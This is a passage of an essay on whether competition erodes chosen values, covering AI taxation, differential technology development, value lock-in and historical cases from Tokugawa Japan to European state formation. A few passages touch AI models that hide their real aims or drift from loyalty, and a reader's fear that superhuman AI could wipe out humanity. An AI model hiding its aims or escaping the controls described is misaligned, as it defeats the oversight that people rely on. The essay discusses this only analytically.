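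Other economists have studied when to tax robots and AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, found that robots should be taxed only until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, retire. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, would start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work. Economists using such models usually judge a tax by its effect on what people consume and how much they work. Someone who also values workers' power over firms and governments might reasonably want the tax to start earlier or last longer.

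In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is the pursuit of endless growth, and that developers working in an economy devoted to growth would in effect train AI to pursue it too. They propose capping resource use, managing AI as a commons and favouring tools that increase people's autonomy over AI agents. These measures would remove some of the pressure that subsidies and taxes leave in place, but if only one country gave up growth, it could still lose ground to richer rivals. Directed technical change is attractive partly because it may let a country protect a value without accepting lasting stagnation.

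### Developing the defences first

Some values depend more on whether people survive a dangerous invention with their freedom intact than on what they earn. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that defences arrive first. Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), recommending that funders and governments consider how technologies affect one another's risks.

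Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a protective technology can work in several ways. It can make a dangerous technology safer, as a seatbelt does for a car. Engineers could have invented the seatbelt before the car, since it needs no engine, but drivers waited decades for it. A protective technology can also defend against a threat, as a vaccine does when researchers develop it before an outbreak. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as wind or solar power can replace coal when it costs less.

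Drago also cites the Apollo programme as evidence that governments can change the order of inventions. The United States paid for technology that had no ordinary market yet, which gave makers of integrated circuits a stable early customer. But it did so because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so Apollo shows only what a government can speed up when competition favours the effort.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He recommends defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge. His examples include better air filtration against disease and more secure software. He points to Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and local governments have kept a lot of power. If more places were that easy to defend,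 people could live by unusual values without needing a singleton to protect them.

Defence of this kind would greatly help the slow-growing factions that Carlsmith and Shulman worried about, but it does much less for a value that competition erodes through the market. An air filter protects a haulier from influenza but not from a rival that allows long shifts. Some protective tools also help attackers, since software that finds security holes for engineers to repair can also find them for thieves.

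Dafoe doubts that differential development is often possible, although he considers it very important. A funder has to find two viable technological paths. This should be hard, because anyone who knows the next viable invention can build a profitable business on it. The better path also has to be one that others are neglecting, or the funder's money makes no difference. The funder then has to predict where both paths lead, including the later inventions each makes possible and their indirect effects on society.

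The need for foresight counts most heavily against ambitious plans to choose between whole ways of living. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian government because it needs central control and tight security, while solar and wind power allow more local control. Someone who acted on this argument in 1960 would have needed to foresee the price of solar panels and the politics of countries that built reactors. The seatbelt required much less foresight, because an engineer only had to expect that faster vehicles would crash and throw passengers forward.

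Research on AI safety falls in between. In the same interview, Wiblin pointed out that nearly everyone wants AI systems to do what people ask and that companies already put some effort into this, so a funder can pay for more of it without having to choose between two separate paths. Dafoe agreed that this was a good bet overall.

### Making safety cheaper

Safety research can reduce the alignment tax and sometimes removes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. People concerned about the safety of advanced AI helped develop the method, and it made AI assistants much more useful. A company that abandoned such training to save money would now probably have a worse product.

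The success had a drawback, which Wiblin raised with Dafoe. By making AI more useful, the method may also have sped up the technology that worried the method's inventors. He thought this was hard to avoid, since people need some way of making advanced AI work. A funder therefore can't assume that a safety method will slow the dangerous technology or leave its pace unchanged.

A published method can help a developer's rivals without any agreement between them, whereas a limit on working hours requires one. One laboratory or foundation can pay for the research, and every competitor can copy the method. The gain could be large, since a competitor that gives up half its growth rate eventually loses almost all of its share, while one that gives up 1% can keep most of it for a long time.

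AI may also make this research cheaper, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents suggests. But people wrote the scoring rubric for that experiment, and many of the most worrying safety problems have no such rubric. To score whether a model is hiding its real aims, for example, researchers would first need a reliable way to discover those aims.

The same AI can also work on making models more powerful, where success is often easier to measure. Suppose that without AI, a safety method would take ten years to develop and the dangerous capability it guards against would take twelve. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capability research three times as fast, the method takes five years and the capability four, so the method arrives a year after the capability instead of two years before it. A developer could assign more of its AI systems to safety to restore the original order,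 but it would then have fewer for the capability research its rivals are still doing.

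## The view that values should not be chosen for the future

A developer that moves AI systems from capability research to safety research has to decide which dangers matter most and what to protect from them. Some critics think, for different reasons, that nobody should make such decisions for future generations. Some say planners know too little. Others point out that every generation has held values its successors rejected. Still others fear that anyone able to steer the world could also oppress it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that descendants have always differed from their ancestors, and that coordination strong enough to prevent this would stop cultures from correcting their mistakes. These arguments are independent and rule out different kinds of steering.

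### What planners can't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances. For example, a haulier might know that a certain bridge floods in March. When it does, she charges more, and customers who can wait will do so even if they have never heard of the bridge. A planner who set the price instead would lose the haulier's knowledge. Hayek later extended the argument to whole ways of living. He argued that people must be free to try them because nobody can say in advance which will work well.

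David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a town could easily ban self-driving lorries when one firm owns two of them. Ten years later, everyone can see what the lorries did to the town, but a ban would be hard to carry out because the drivers have left and the new warehouses were built without room for human drivers.

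Both arguments are strong objections to detailed plans for a distant society. They are weaker objections to limits on harms that anyone can foresee, such as crashes caused by tired drivers. Prices also leave out harms to people who are neither buying nor selling. A company releasing a new AI system also acts in ignorance, so ignorance alone doesn't favour releasing it over waiting. Collingridge himself concluded that people should prefer technologies they can still correct later.

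Faster progress would make his dilemma worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate an end to the Cuban missile crisis, believed the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. In the paper's scenario, where history runs ten times faster, the whole crisis lasts 31 hours.

### What earlier generations would have fixed

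If a world government in 1700 had made its values permanent, slavery would probably still be legal and many people would have no right to choose their religion. People alive today presumably hold some values that will look as bad in 2300, and they can't tell which. The philosopher William MacAskill based much of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on this worry. Stein writes in a review of the book, *What We Owe the Future, William MacAskill*, that MacAskill expects later generations to have greater insight and compares society to molten glass, which people should keep fluid for them.

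The argument assumes that values tend to improve when people are free to change them, which is hard to establish. In the post *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson (2026) asks readers to imagine giving elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and factual knowledge. If they would soon think much as people do now, modern values may owe more to modern circumstances than to moral insight. People who grow up surrounded by AI could likewise drop those values because their circumstances are different, without having gained any moral insight.

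People have been wrong about values in the past, which is a good reason to avoid making any value permanent. But it is a weak argument against steering altogether, since a law that expires after twenty years leaves the next generation free to disagree.

### Who would hold the wheel

In an argument published by Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make a totalitarian state last. Such a state is most likely to change course when its leader dies, so it needs successors who believe in the system. They may lose their faith if they see richer and freer countries, but a state that isolates them falls behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a government without rivals escapes this dilemma, and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

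Other critics object to steering itself, whatever its results. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. A review of MacAskill's book published by the American Institute for Economic Research attacks its suggestion that the world might stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a firm from dominating a market. The reviewer thinks the history of competition law gives reason to doubt that enforcers can be trusted with human reproduction.

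These are strong objections to a central power with wide discretion, but they apply much less to a fuel tax that voters can repeal. Declining to steer also doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed, since one company or state might win the competition outright and then face no rivals either.

### Descendants who differ

Hanson's argument is more fundamental because he doubts that the values of the living deserve special protection at all. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures vary enormously and that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that people's descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody ever builds advanced AI, perhaps soon enough for people to meet those descendants and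 quarrel with them. He adds that if voters had foreseen the changes people now call progress, they would probably have blocked most of them.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AI systems are our descendants too. He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes how a person's descendants behave, and thinks that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers give AI systems human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law, and the systems will pass these on when they help build their successors. He therefore compares someone who fears AI systems to a person who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber those who stay.

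This view is weakest where it relies on AI systems inheriting human traits. If they resemble people because developers train them to, the resemblance will last only as long as developers have reason to keep it, and Hendrycks doubts that they will. People also aren't obliged to obey an instinct just because natural selection favours it. Hanson's 2023 essay relied partly on a forecast that AI was at least decades from replacing people in most tasks. That forecast looks much less reliable now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research.

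One reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* replied that he welcomes new technology and fears only that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, as humans have wiped out less intelligent species. A person can accept grandchildren with strange values and still object to being killed by them. Hanson answers that human generations aren't guaranteed to replace each other peacefully either, if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

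People also disagree about the factual question of how far human values can change. In an exchange reported in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a participant called Katja suggests that people's means change a great deal while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays the same because humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people today. If Katja is right, AI would be a much larger break with the past than any human generation has been.

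### Why Hanson wants cultures to compete

Hanson does not welcome every change in values. He thinks modern culture is drifting into error because so little now corrects it. Thousands of small societies once followed different customs, and those with ruinous customs shrank or copied their neighbours. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his view that there are now far fewer distinct cultures, that activism and status drive much faster change, and that there is much less selection against harmful customs. He considers falling birth rates the clearest symptom, and predicts that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years as populations shrink.

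If each of 100 independent cultures has a 10% chance of adopting a ruinous custom, some will almost certainly avoid it, whereas a single world culture has a 10% chance of ruin. But if each of the 100 has a 1% chance of releasing a weapon that kills everyone, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Cultural variety therefore protects people from mistakes that stay local but increases the risk of mistakes that harm everyone, so how far to let cultures compete depends on which kind AI makes more common.

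Hanson worries that global governance would remove the remaining competition. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that old software becomes so tangled that its owners eventually discard it, that legal codes grow more complex, and that older firms grow more slowly, while open industries and whole biospheres keep renewing themselves. He leaves open which group a world government would belong to. These analogies can't settle the matter, though he also cites a 2023 study that found ancient states became more vulnerable as they aged.

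He is open to some forms of steering. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on a measurable goal and betting markets predict which policy would achieve it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he calls it the most promising cure for cultural drift that he can think of, but admits that most societies might use it for something else. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes the result he fears, a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and keep its residents content. It suppresses every rival, and its population lives comfortably but shrinks towards extinction.

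When Hanson calls a culture mistaken, he mostly means that it is bad at surviving and reproducing. But someone may prefer a society where women are free to have few children, even knowing that it will shrink. His forecast that innovation will stop also assumes that research needs people, and it would be wrong if AI took over much of the research. His case for variety doesn't depend on that standard or that assumption. Anyone who thinks their own values might be wrong has a reason to want other societies to try different ones.

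### Has competition spread good values?

Techno-optimists make a more hopeful case against steering. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that markets and new technology have made nearly everyone richer, and that inventors keep only a small share of the value of their inventions, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of about 2%. Competition forces firms to pass on the rest through lower prices and better products, whether or not they care about their customers.

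Competition may also have spread freedom, if Tilly was right that governments became more responsive because they needed their citizens. But in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin summarised, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called liberal democracy an aberration that arose from this need. The techno-optimist has to show that competition will keep rewarding freedom when machines do the work, and the price of a television is little evidence of that.

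### How AI could make values permanent

No government has been able to make its values permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove the usual causes of change. They argue that this would make it feasible to lock in values, but say little about how likely that is.

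To make an institution last, its founders would first have to record its values. A written constitution is short, and later judges dispute what it means. With AGI, the founders could store entire minds that understand the values in detail, and these minds could be consulted about cases nobody foresaw. Error correction of the kind Shulman imagined for space probes would keep copies of the minds accurate, and storing the copies in many places would protect them from accidents.

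The institution would then need staff who stay loyal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they age and die. AI systems need not die, and the institution could test them in thousands of simulated crises before trusting them. Their values might still change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often, or use an original copy for important decisions and give it only the information it needs. It could also let many systems vote, though this won't help if they all share the same flaw. If each of eleven systems has an independent 10% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, the majority goes wrong about three times in 10,000.

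Finally, the institution would have to defend itself against rivals. If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, it could run enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else, and would only need to stop them from building terrible weapons, forming a rival power or leaving for space. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such a society could last a trillion years if it met no aliens. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal.

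Ending death might matter less by itself than Caplan's argument suggests. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average, since most lose office in other ways. An institution run by AI would prevent those losses of office too.

Nobody has to plan this from the start. A government could secure a few decades of stability and extend them later. And if the world has even a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, the chance that it will have done so is about 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand.

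Not everyone finds the case for lock-in convincing. Holden Karnofsky, who had used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that his treatment of it was hand-wavy. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) acknowledges that arbitrary choices have often done harm for decades, but criticizes the book as too vague about which new properties of AI would make them permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* specifies many of these properties, but they are predictions about machines that nobody has built.

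### Leaving it to competition is also a choice

If people decline to choose values for the future, competition can still determine it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks agriculture arose this way: farmers spread because farming gave them a competitive advantage, though no one had voted for the way of life that came with it. He finds it hard to see what could prevent such a future without a world government, strong agreements among states, or defences so good that no one need fear a rival.

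Bostrom's scenarios suggest that competition may destroy good values as readily as a bad planner would. This weakens the arguments from ignorance and error, but it doesn't answer Hanson, who thinks that selection at least keeps a society alive, or Caplan, who prefers the risks of many rivals to those of one ruler.

### Protecting the ability to choose

MacAskill proposes protecting the conditions under which people can change their minds. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants a morally exploratory world that keeps as many options open as possible. Prospect magazine's review describes the aim as protecting "meta-values", such as reason, empathy and a willingness to let opinions compete, rather than any particular moral code.

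The most ambitious version is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested it might take centuries, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson replied that ordinary choices about where to live or what to build add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, so preventing them would require a very intrusive world government. He also argued that people would grow used to a static world of discussion, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people who stopped building and experimenting might reason worse about morality.

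Ord wants only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This approach would avoid much of the intrusion, but it would allow most of the gradual changes Hanson has in mind, so it would keep far fewer options open than the name suggests.

MacAskill's later work seeks to prevent less but calls for earlier action. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, so that no one can seize lasting control. It also recommends designing rules early for property in space and the rights of digital beings. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argued that people won't necessarily converge on good values even if they avoid catastrophe. Keeping options open is therefore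 worth little unless people also reflect well and bargain with those who disagree.

### Do procedures escape the objections?

Choosing procedures takes less foresight than choosing final aims. A legislator who doesn't know what AI systems will do can still require that any government be able to switch off its own. Spreading power also answers Caplan better than any list of good values could, and it preserves some of the variety that Hanson wants.

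They do less well against the argument from error, because a procedure is a value too. Most rulers in 1700 would have rejected open debate about religion as firmly as they would have rejected democracy. Keeping options open also means ruling some out, as Germany's constitution does when it forbids amendments that abolish democracy so that later voters can still vote. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar proposal for AI, an institution that could be changed only through a few approved sources, such as elections or moral reflection. Its founders would still have to decide which sources to approve.

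Procedures also put those who follow them at some disadvantage in competition. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to develop, and a country waits three months before deploying it so that people can object. If the wait delays the next generation, the country grows 80% as fast as a rival that doesn't wait. If the two started with equal resources, the country would have about 6% of their combined resources once the rival had grown a millionfold. But if its engineers can begin the next generation while the public debates the previous one, the country may lose almost nothing.

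Other procedures vary in the same way. Open debate can help a country compete by exposing mistakes that a secretive government would repeat, though it also shows rivals what the country is doing. A country that keeps staff trained to take over from its AI systems has to keep paying them. Dividing data centres among several countries may make them more expensive to run, and no country would want to do it alone. Procedural values avoid much of the case against choosing for the future, but they need protection from competition as other values do, and some would need rivals to accept the same rules.

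### What people want AI to respect

If someone has to choose at least the procedures, it matters how far people agree. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants agreed on most of the suggestions, and often wanted the model to be balanced and objective. They split over whether it should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and Anthropic left statements that divided people in this way out of the constitution it wrote from the results.

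OpenAI carried out a larger international exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests. Their rankings mostly agreed with the company's existing rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules that conflicted with them. The agreement is encouraging for everyday behaviour, but people may like the same answer for different reasons, and the company decided which requests to ask about and which changes to accept. Neither exercise asked people what they would give up to keep a value if a rival dropped it.

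People agree less about who should be in charge. When the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most people outside the two countries that lead in building AI therefore would not trust either one to set its rules.

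## Has competition overridden values in the past?

Countries that trust neither the United States nor China to set rules for AI could write their own, but only if keeping those rules doesn't leave them too far behind. Dafoe and the founders of Mechanize both use history to argue that such countries would have little freedom to do so. The historical evidence is hard to interpret. A good test case needs people who held a value on reflection, a rival who gained by doing without it, and evidence that the rival's gain caused the value to be lost. Most famous cases lack at least one of these.

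### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Local smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades rival warlords were arming thousands of foot soldiers with guns. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars and ruled Japan from 1603 as shoguns, military governors who acted in the emperor's name. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, popularised the claim that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. In Perrin's account, samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, so Japan's rulers let gun-making dwindle.

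Historians of Japan dispute much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside with plenty of guns, which farmers used to protect crops from boar and deer. Samurai armies also kept gunners. The shoguns did license guns and limit who could make them, but a family that had just won a civil war had an obvious reason to keep weapons away from rebels, whether or not it valued swordsmanship. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who dominated Japan before the Tokugawa, had confiscated farmers' swords as well as their guns in 1588.

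Japan did largely stop improving its guns. After the shogun's army put down the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, Japan had no large war for over two centuries. Its soldiers still carried matchlocks when European armies had moved on to flintlocks and then to percussion caps. The shoguns could safely let this happen because the sea kept foreign armies away and no lord at home was strong enough to challenge them. The case is evidence that a weapon can stop improving when competition is weak, but not that a country renounced one for the sake of a value.

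The social order is a better test. The shoguns suppressed Christianity, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and kept a system of hereditary ranks with the samurai at the top. But they let Dutch and Chinese merchants trade at Nagasaki, and Japan also dealt with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. Officials learned through these contacts that Britain was defeating China in the Opium War, and in 1842 they withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships. They were responding to a threat before it reached them, as Dafoe's theory predicts.

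In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) with four American warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's coastal guns could not have stopped him. Japan signed a treaty with the United States in 1854, and further treaties in 1858 exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and limited the tariffs Japan could charge. Many samurai in the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to drive the foreigners out. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a Western fleet silenced Chōshū's coastal forts in 1864. Both domains then bought Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate.

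The new government, named after the Meiji emperor, abolished the domains in 1871 and began conscripting commoners in 1873. In 1876 it ended the samurai's stipends and forbade nearly all of them to wear swords. The next year its conscript army defeated the last big samurai revolt, 24 years after Perry's arrival.

This is good evidence that a large military advantage at close range can quickly break a social order. The Meiji leaders openly imitated their rivals under the slogan "rich country, strong army". But the shogunate already had weak finances and discontented lower samurai, so Perry may only have hastened its fall. The samurai, about 6% of the population, had also imposed the old order on everyone else. Commoners gained the freedom to choose an occupation, although some rioted against conscription. The Meiji leaders also kept the country's independence, language and emperor, and they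 chose among foreign models, basing much of their constitution on Prussia's and much of their navy on Britain's.

### What farming did to health and equality

Farming displaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere, so it is the largest case of one way of living replacing another. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He gave no figures, but archaeologists have some.

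At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists compared the skeletons of hunter-gatherers with those of people who took up intensive maize farming there around 1150. Jared Diamond summarised the results in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). Defects in tooth enamel, a sign of poor nutrition in childhood, were nearly 50% more common among the farmers. Signs of anaemia were four times as common, bone damage from infection was three times as common, and life expectancy at birth was about 19 years, compared with 26 for the hunter-gatherers.

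Skeletal evidence can be misleading, though. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves an undamaged skeleton, while someone who lives with it for years leaves a damaged one. More damage can therefore mean better survival. A growing population also has more children, which lowers the average age of the dead in its cemeteries even if nobody's chances of survival have got worse.

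Height avoids some of these problems. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied 167 ancient Europeans and used DNA to adjust for how tall each was likely to grow. After this adjustment, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than people who lived before farming. This suggests that the farmers had worse food or more disease as children.

Inequality seems to have risen as well. Timothy Kohler and colleagues (2017) compared house sizes at 63 archaeological sites, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one household has nearly all the space. The median was 0.17 for hunter-gatherers and 0.35 for farmers. House size is only a rough guide to wealth, and people who frequently move have little reason to build large houses.

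Farmers prevailed even though they were shorter and sicker than foragers. The economist Samuel Bowles (2011) estimated that the first cereal farmers also got less food for an hour's work. But settled families could have children closer together. Suppose 1,000 farmers and 1,000 foragers live in neighbouring valleys, and the farmers' numbers grow by 0.5% a year while the foragers' stay the same. After 500 years there are about 12,000 farmers, who need more land and can take it because they outnumber the foragers. Ancient DNA from Europe is consistent with this account, since the early farmers there descended mostly from people who had moved in from Anatolia, and only partly from local foragers.

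The process could also be very slow. Foragers on the coasts of southern Scandinavia kept fishing and hunting for more than a thousand years after farmers settled in what is now northern Germany. In the Arctic and the Kalahari, where crops grow badly, people lived by hunting and gathering into the twentieth century.

Farming is strong evidence that a way of life can spread without making people better off, and that the disadvantage can last for thousands of years. It is much weaker evidence about whether competition overrides chosen values. Nobody knows what foragers thought about farming, or whether any of them considered and rejected it. Since the change took many generations, most people probably grew up as farmers, or as foragers with slightly less land than their parents, and never faced a choice between the two.

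### War and the shape of states

Charles Tilly traced the modern state to war. European rulers needed soldiers and money to win wars, so they built tax offices and bureaucracies to get them. Rulers who did not tended to lose their land. By his count, Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

The political scientist Spruyt (1994) offers a rival explanation in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*. By the early fourteenth century, territorial kingdoms such as France were competing with the Italian city-states and with leagues of towns such as the Hanseatic League for the profits of long-distance trade. The cities did very well at first, but by about 1650 the territorial states had displaced them.

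In Spruyt's view, kings won largely because they had clear authority over everyone inside a fixed border. A king could stop a town from enjoying his protection without paying for it, and could gradually impose a single coinage and set of weights and measures. This made trade cheaper and left more money for war. Other rulers also preferred to deal with a king because he could make his subjects keep an agreement, whereas a league's envoy might not speak for all its towns. People in the leagues and city-states then switched allegiance to kings or copied how they governed.

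If Spruyt is right, many towns lost their self-government partly because their own merchants found an arrangement that served them better. That is weaker evidence of competition overriding a value than conquest would be, since some of the people affected might have endorsed the change. Spruyt also warns against assuming that an institution must have been efficient because it survived, so he compares the options people had at the time. Some towns kept a good deal of independence. Hamburg and Bremen, both once leading members of the Hanseatic League, still govern themselves as states within Germany.

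*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions another part of Tilly's account. It argues that rulers take as much revenue as they can even when no foreign army threatens them, because they also have rivals at home. Competition produces large but loosely governed empires where states have little contact and, if independence is worth having, large, centralised states where they have a lot. Better transport and communications make it cheaper to govern a province directly, so on this account a new road could lead to a province losing its autonomy even if its ruler had nobody to fight.

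Others still give war a large role. Works in Progress' *The Entrepreneurial State* argues that more effective states tended to win Europe's wars, which may have compensated for some of the damage. The wars ruined prosperous cities and killed people such as William Gascoigne, the inventor of the telescopic sight, who died in battle at 32. A state that is effective in war isn't necessarily a good one to live in.

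Europe may be a poor guide to other places. Spruyt, in *War Trade and State Formation*, notes that the European kind of state was transplanted around the world after it had displaced its rivals at home. Outside pressure shaped the new states elsewhere much more than it had shaped those in Europe, and they formed far faster. Many of the people in them lived under colonial rule and could not choose whether to copy or reject the model.

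### When competition rewarded better treatment

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that pressure from rival states shapes how a state treats its people, and that technology affects which kind of treatment makes a state stronger. RAND, an American research organisation, makes the related argument that nations have declined because their institutions and social contract no longer suited the competition of their time, as well as because they lagged in technology or production.

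Military competition helped to entrench serfdom in Prussia and later helped to end it. In 1653 Prussia's ruler needed money for a standing army, and he got it from the nobles by confirming their power over the peasants on their estates. In 1806 Napoleon, whose armies drew on mass conscription, routed the Prussians at Jena. The next year the king issued an edict to abolish serfdom, partly because his reformers believed that free men would work and fight harder.

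*Education and Military Rivalry* (Philippe Aghion, Xavier Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) studied European countries over about 150 years and a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Governments invested more in education when they faced military threats, and democracies increased their investment more than other states did. The schools also taught obedience and patriotism, so more schooling didn't always mean more freedom.

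War helped to extend the vote too. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, having needed them as soldiers and munitions workers in the First World War. That year Woodrow Wilson asked the United States Senate to approve women's suffrage as a war measure. But war was only one cause, since campaigners had demanded the vote for decades and women in New Zealand had won it in 1893 without a war.

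These cases count against any general claim that competition destroys good values. They are less reassuring about AI if states stop needing their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Two centuries of new technology

Individual cases can't show how often competition pushes countries to accept an invention. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tried to measure this with data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they calculated how much use of each technology had grown per person. They stopped counting a technology once it became outdated, so that a country didn't appear backward for sending fewer telegrams after it got telephones.

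They measured competition by how evenly states shared power, on the theory that disputes are more likely when many states are of similar strength. If π is a state's share of the world's military, industrial and demographic resources and *n* is the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

This measure of concentration equals 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has everything. In the main regression, growth in the use of a technology falls by 0.336 for each unit of concentration. A one-standard-deviation drop in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, goes with growth of about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. At the faster rate, the use of a typical technology would triple in twenty years instead of growing 2.3-fold.

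Milner and Solstad explain this with a model in which a government receives support from both those who would gain from a technology and those who would lose. Both groups suffer if the country loses a dispute with a foreign power. As disputes become more likely, even the technology's opponents have a reason to want a stronger country, so they offer the government less in return for blocking it. Consistent with this explanation, the relationship became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use.

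Their main regression, which also includes wars, regime type and the spread of technology from other countries, accounts for only about 9% of the variation between countries, technologies and years. Concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. This would fit a theory in which competition affects the general speed of change much more than it affects any one country's use of any one technology.

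The number of observations, more than 80,000, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the data contain only 188 yearly figures, and those for neighbouring years are very similar. Milner and Solstad checked the result in many ways, such as allowing for the Cold War and the years just after each world war. They also found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. They acknowledge that this establishes the order of the changes, not that one caused the other.

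Sweden's railways show how competition might override values. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting state money for railways, and private attempts to build them had failed. Landowners feared that industry would weaken them politically, and some opponents said trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War broke out, Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for the main lines. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

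The study measures how fast countries adopted technology but doesn't measure what they gave up for it. Milner and Solstad mostly attribute resistance to vested interests, and the Swedish landowners fit that description. The same pressure would presumably defeat people who opposed a technology for reasons they endorsed on reflection, but we can't tell the two kinds of resistance apart from the data. Countries also adopted technology faster as they became more democratic, so in these data new technology and political freedom often advanced together.

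Dafoe's example of Britain's electricity supply is closer to a case of a chosen value giving way. According to Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers, 70 power stations and ten different frequencies shortly before the First World War. British law favoured local control and gave councils the right to buy out private suppliers. Large linked stations in cities such as Chicago produced cheaper power, partly because factories and households need it at different times of day and so can share generators. The war exposed the weakness of the British system, and in 1926 Parliament created a central board to build a national grid.

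This pressure was much milder than Perry's gunboats, because Parliament could have kept the small stations if voters had been willing to pay for them. The change took decades, and councils went on distributing electricity until the government nationalised the industry in 1948. The councils' defence of their stations is also mixed evidence of a chosen value, because many councils earned money from them.

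### States that left the race

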